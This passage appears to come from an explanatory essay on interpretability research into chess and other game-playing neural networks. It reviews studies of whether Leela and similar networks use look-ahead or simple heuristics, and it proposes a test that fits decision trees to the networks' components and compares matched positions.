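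Much of Leela's computation also happens in its 360 attention heads. Its MLP layers are unusually narrow, with 1,024 neurons where a typical transformer of the same width would have 3,072, and the look-ahead components that researchers have found are all attention heads. Heads can implement heuristics too. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes Litman's ablation study of one head in Maia-3, another network that imitates human players. That head suppresses aimless knight moves, and rules fitted only to MLP neurons would miss it. Leela's attention is also hard to describe with simple rules because an extra component called smolgen adjusts it using information from the whole board.

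The hardest problem is deciding what counts as a simple feature. If a tree can check only what stands on each square, it needs seven checks to recognise that a rook attacks a square seven squares away, one for the rook and one for each of the six empty squares in between. The Othello trees allowed only four checks per path. A ready-made feature, "a rook attacks this square", would reduce this to one check, but it already describes where a piece could move next.

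In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) study richer features in a larger Leela network and write rules for some of them. (This is a different Lin from the one who studied Othello.) One rule covers squares from which an enemy rook or queen could give check, if it can get there within two moves and at most two pieces stand in the way. Another covers squares where the enemy queen threatens immediate checkmate, and establishing that threat requires considering the king's replies.

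If the program that computes a decision tree's features looks ahead, the tree could match a network that looks ahead, and a researcher might wrongly call the tree a heuristic. Unrestricted maps between networks and algorithms cause the same problem.

### Concepts in AlphaZero and Leela

Researchers have matched parts of several game-playing networks with human concepts, which is a first step towards a list of rules. In 2022, McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing itself. They trained probes for chess concepts at different layers and points in training. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* gives the example of the bishop pair, the advantage of still having both bishops. Probes detected it most clearly very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

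Like other probe results, these don't show whether the network uses the concept, and they fit both accounts of how it plays. A player who relies on heuristics needs to know who has more material, and so does a player who calculates, because they still have to judge the positions where their calculations end.

Probes can find only the concepts that researchers think of testing. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit by rewriting a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) uses them to look for features connected with Leela's plans. The method plays out a good line and a worse line from the same position, then separates the features the two lines share from those that differ. Hand-picked examples include a feature that seems to mark protected pieces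 and another that seems to mark rook threats.

But the features hardly distinguished good lines from worse ones. A linear classifier using all of them reached an F1 score of only 0.578, where guessing would give about 0.5 if both kinds were equally common. The results are also weak evidence about look-ahead, because Poupart ran the network on positions from later in each line. A feature found there may simply describe that later position, and may not have been active when the network chose the first move.

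*Chessformer* (2026) applies a related method to Maia-3. Many of the 8,192 features correspond to tactics such as forks and pins, and they are most active on the squares involved. We would expect a fork detector in a network that favours forks because of how they look, but a network that calculates could also use one to select which moves to analyse.

*Playing Dumb* judges its dictionaries by how well the best feature matches each of its 93 concepts. This is a reasonable check on a dictionary, but it is a much easier test than labelling most of the components. Each concept could have a good match among the 16,384 features while thousands of them had no label. The study also averages activations over the whole board before looking for features, so its results can't show which squares a feature is active on.

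### The closest attempt so far

Lin and colleagues come closest to running the tests on Leela, though on the newer BT4 network. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) gives BT4's size as 1,536 MLP neurons and 32 attention heads per layer, and notes that the look-ahead results come from the smaller network. Lin and colleagues trained sparse replacements for every MLP and attention layer, each with 16,384 features, of which 30 are active at any square.

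The researchers wrote rules for a selection of these features and measured precision, the share of a feature's activity that fits the rule, and recall, the share of the rule's cases in which the feature is active. A feature for enemy knights scored 100% on both. The feature for the enemy queen's mating threats had 67% precision and 10% recall. The researchers suggest that low recall often means the rule is too broad and the feature covers a narrower case. They chose which features to describe, so we can't infer from these figures what share of all features would get a label.

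Three chess players also rated how consistent the positions that activated each feature were, without knowing the feature's type. On a scale from 1 to 5, the MLP replacements averaged 4.15 and the original MLP neurons 2.05. The neurons' low score is a reason for caution in any study that fits rules to single neurons, although a decision tree might find a pattern that a person overlooks.

Their main example is a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. A black rook defends the knight on g7 but not the pawn behind it on h7. When the researchers copied the feature for "defended by an enemy rook" from g7 to h7, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. Disabling a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 raised the probability to 90.6%, almost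 the same as removing the pawn from the board. The researchers attribute this to the pawn protecting the queen on h3, which makes the network less likely to move the queen.

These interventions connect a mistake with a labelled feature, as a test of errors should. But they cover only one position. A proper test would mean disabling the same feature in many positions and predicting in advance which moves will change.

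Lin and colleagues also measured how much the features depend on one another. For positions in which the network clearly preferred one move, they took the features that most influenced each of its two leading moves. Removing an earlier feature changed later features for the same move by an average of 67.1%, and those for the other move by only 1.8%. The 67.1% figure may not count against a bag of heuristics, even though its rules should act largely independently, because later layers always build on earlier ones. Othello-GPT might score just as high, since its legal-move detectors depend on its representation of the board. The 1.8% figure suggests that the network mostly works out support for each move separately, which is consistent with the lack of evidence that it compares lines before the final scoring step.

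The researchers measured how closely each replacement reproduces the output of the layer it imitates. The replacements explain more than 60% of the variance in every layer. This does not show how well Leela would play with the replacements in place, because small errors could accumulate over 15 layers.

### Attempts in other games

*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) extracts written rules from the part of KataGo that estimates who is winning. Each rule adds to or subtracts from the estimate when certain stones are all present (AND) or when at least one of them is (OR). A fairly short list of these rules is enough to account for the estimate on a given board, which resembles a bag of heuristics, but most of the rules involve many stones, so they are not simple features. The rules also describe the network's output without being assigned to components, so researchers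 can't disable a rule inside the network.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines an agent that plays a strategy game in which players search for a hidden enemy general. It reports that most of the agent's 56 attention heads have no clear interpretation. One head does seem to track where the enemy general might be, but the study didn't test whether that head influences the agent's moves. Many heads also appear to change function when the situation changes, for example after first contact with the enemy. If Leela's components do the same, a label based on quiet positions could be wrong in tactical ones.

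### A study that fits heuristics to Leela

A better test of look-ahead would begin by building the strongest rival that uses only heuristics. A suitable limit on its rules is that no feature may refer to a piece on a square it doesn't currently occupy. The basic feature list would contain only what stands on each square, and an extended list would add what each piece currently attacks and defends. Both lists would exclude threats of checkmate and squares a piece could reach in two moves.

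The researchers would then fit a tree to each MLP neuron, using positions drawn half from ordinary games and half from tactical puzzles. If they used only ordinary games, the trees might do badly on puzzles only because the training data contained few such positions. They would test the trees on new positions of both kinds. If single neurons prove too inconsistent, they could use sparse features instead.

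The next step is to run Leela with the trees in place of the neurons. Let $D$ be the distance between the altered network's move probabilities and those of the original, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two are identical. The share of the neurons' contribution that the trees recover is then

$$R = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{trees}}}{D_{\text{average}}},$$

where $D_{\text{average}}$ is the distance when every one of those neurons stays at its average activation. Suppose that averaging the neurons gives a distance of 2.0 in both quiet positions and puzzles, while the trees give 0.4 in quiet positions and 1.6 in puzzles. The trees then recover 80% in quiet positions but only 20% in puzzles.

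Such a gap would suggest that the neurons do something in puzzles that current features can't describe. But puzzles are also sharper than quiet positions, and the trees might just be bad at sharp positions. One-move puzzles, such as capturing an undefended queen, would help separate the two explanations. If the trees do well on those and badly on three-move puzzles, sharpness alone can't explain the gap.

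The final MLP layer is a good place to start because it has only 1,024 neurons, no later layer can magnify the trees' errors, and it displaces the winning move in many of the forgotten puzzles. If trees reproduced the layer's shift towards safe moves, researchers would have explicit rules for what they now call a preference for safety.

The attention heads need a separate test, since they could carry look-ahead even if trees replaced every MLP neuron. Writing rules for where a head attends would not be enough, because a head whose attention follows a simple rule may still help the network look ahead. A rook head, for example, connects squares that a rook could move between, but it may carry information about a rook that hasn't arrived yet. L12H12 is a better head to test. The researchers could fit a tree that predicts, from the current position alone, which square this head attends to from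 the first move's target square, then force the head to follow the tree. If Leela still solved its puzzles, a sacrifice pattern would be enough to explain what the head does.

### Matched positions

The small network that Jenner and colleagues used to choose their altered positions can't screen out patterns that only Leela has learned. The version of Leela with trees would screen them out better, because it contains the heuristics that the researchers could find in Leela.

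They would look for pairs of positions for which the most important trees give the same answers, so that the version with trees gives the move almost the same probability in both. A chess engine would confirm that the move wins in one position and fails in the other because of what happens two moves later. In the puzzle with the knight sacrifice on g6, for example, the change should leave the knight, the capturing pawn and the king in place but stop the rook from giving checkmate on h4.

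The researchers must not use Leela's response to choose the pairs, because they are testing whether Leela responds at all. Jenner and colleagues kept only positions in which Leela's probability for the move fell sharply, which made sense because they were trying to locate the cause of the change.

| Measurement | Only heuristics | Look-ahead as well |
|---|---|---|
| Trees in quiet positions | Recover most of the neurons' contribution | Recover most of it |
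| Trees in three-move puzzles | Recover about as much | Recover much less |
| Adding features about future moves | Helps little, or equally everywhere | Helps mainly in three-move puzzles |
| Matched positions | Leela's preference hardly changes | Leela's preference follows the outcome |

Given existing results, the trees will probably work well in the final layer but badly in the middle layers on difficult puzzles. If the trees did badly everywhere, the study would show only that the researchers had not found a good set of rules.

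Leela could also respond to the matched positions because the trees missed one of its patterns. Sorting the pairs by Cruz's types of line would help check for this, because a missed sacrifice pattern should matter when the opponent recaptures on the same square, but not when all three moves go to different squares. Some other mechanism might still fit all the results, as with the small XOR networks, but it would have to make the same predictions as look-ahead on each type of line.

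### Othello-GPT and the Sokoban agent as controls

The procedure should also be tested on a network where it should find no look-ahead. Othello-GPT is suitable because predicting legal moves never requires look-ahead. Singh and colleagues have already fitted the trees and swapped them in, so the main addition would be matched pairs of boards with the same legal moves now but different legal moves two turns later. The network's predictions should be nearly the same for both boards in a pair. A large difference would mean that the matching method picks up something other than look-ahead. Comparing short lines of discs with long ones would also show how much accuracy the trees lose when a rule has too many conditions.

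The Sokoban agent is the opposite case, because researchers have traced its planning in the weights. Trees would predict its path channels from the walls, boxes and targets near each square. They should do well next to a box or target, where paths begin, and worse further along a route. Matched levels would look the same near the box but differ in a distant wall that turns one route into a dead end. Given enough time to compute, the agent should change its first push, while a version with trees in place of the channels should not. The trees would have to replace the channels at every step, because the agent carries its state from one move to the next and could otherwise keep the old plan in memory. If the procedure missed the planning here, a negative result for Leela would be very weak evidence that Leela doesn't plan.

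In Go, ladders provide ready-made matched positions. A ladder is a chase across the board in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group, and a single distant stone can decide whether the group escapes. Moving that stone would reverse the outcome but leave the start of the ladder unchanged, so a network that relied only on nearby patterns should choose the same move in both positions. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) trained probes on two Go networks to detect patterns that human commentators mention. Of the four board patterns it tested, ladders were by far the hardest to detect. They were easier to detect in the network trained by reinforcement learning than in the one trained to imitate human moves, which often misplayed ladders.
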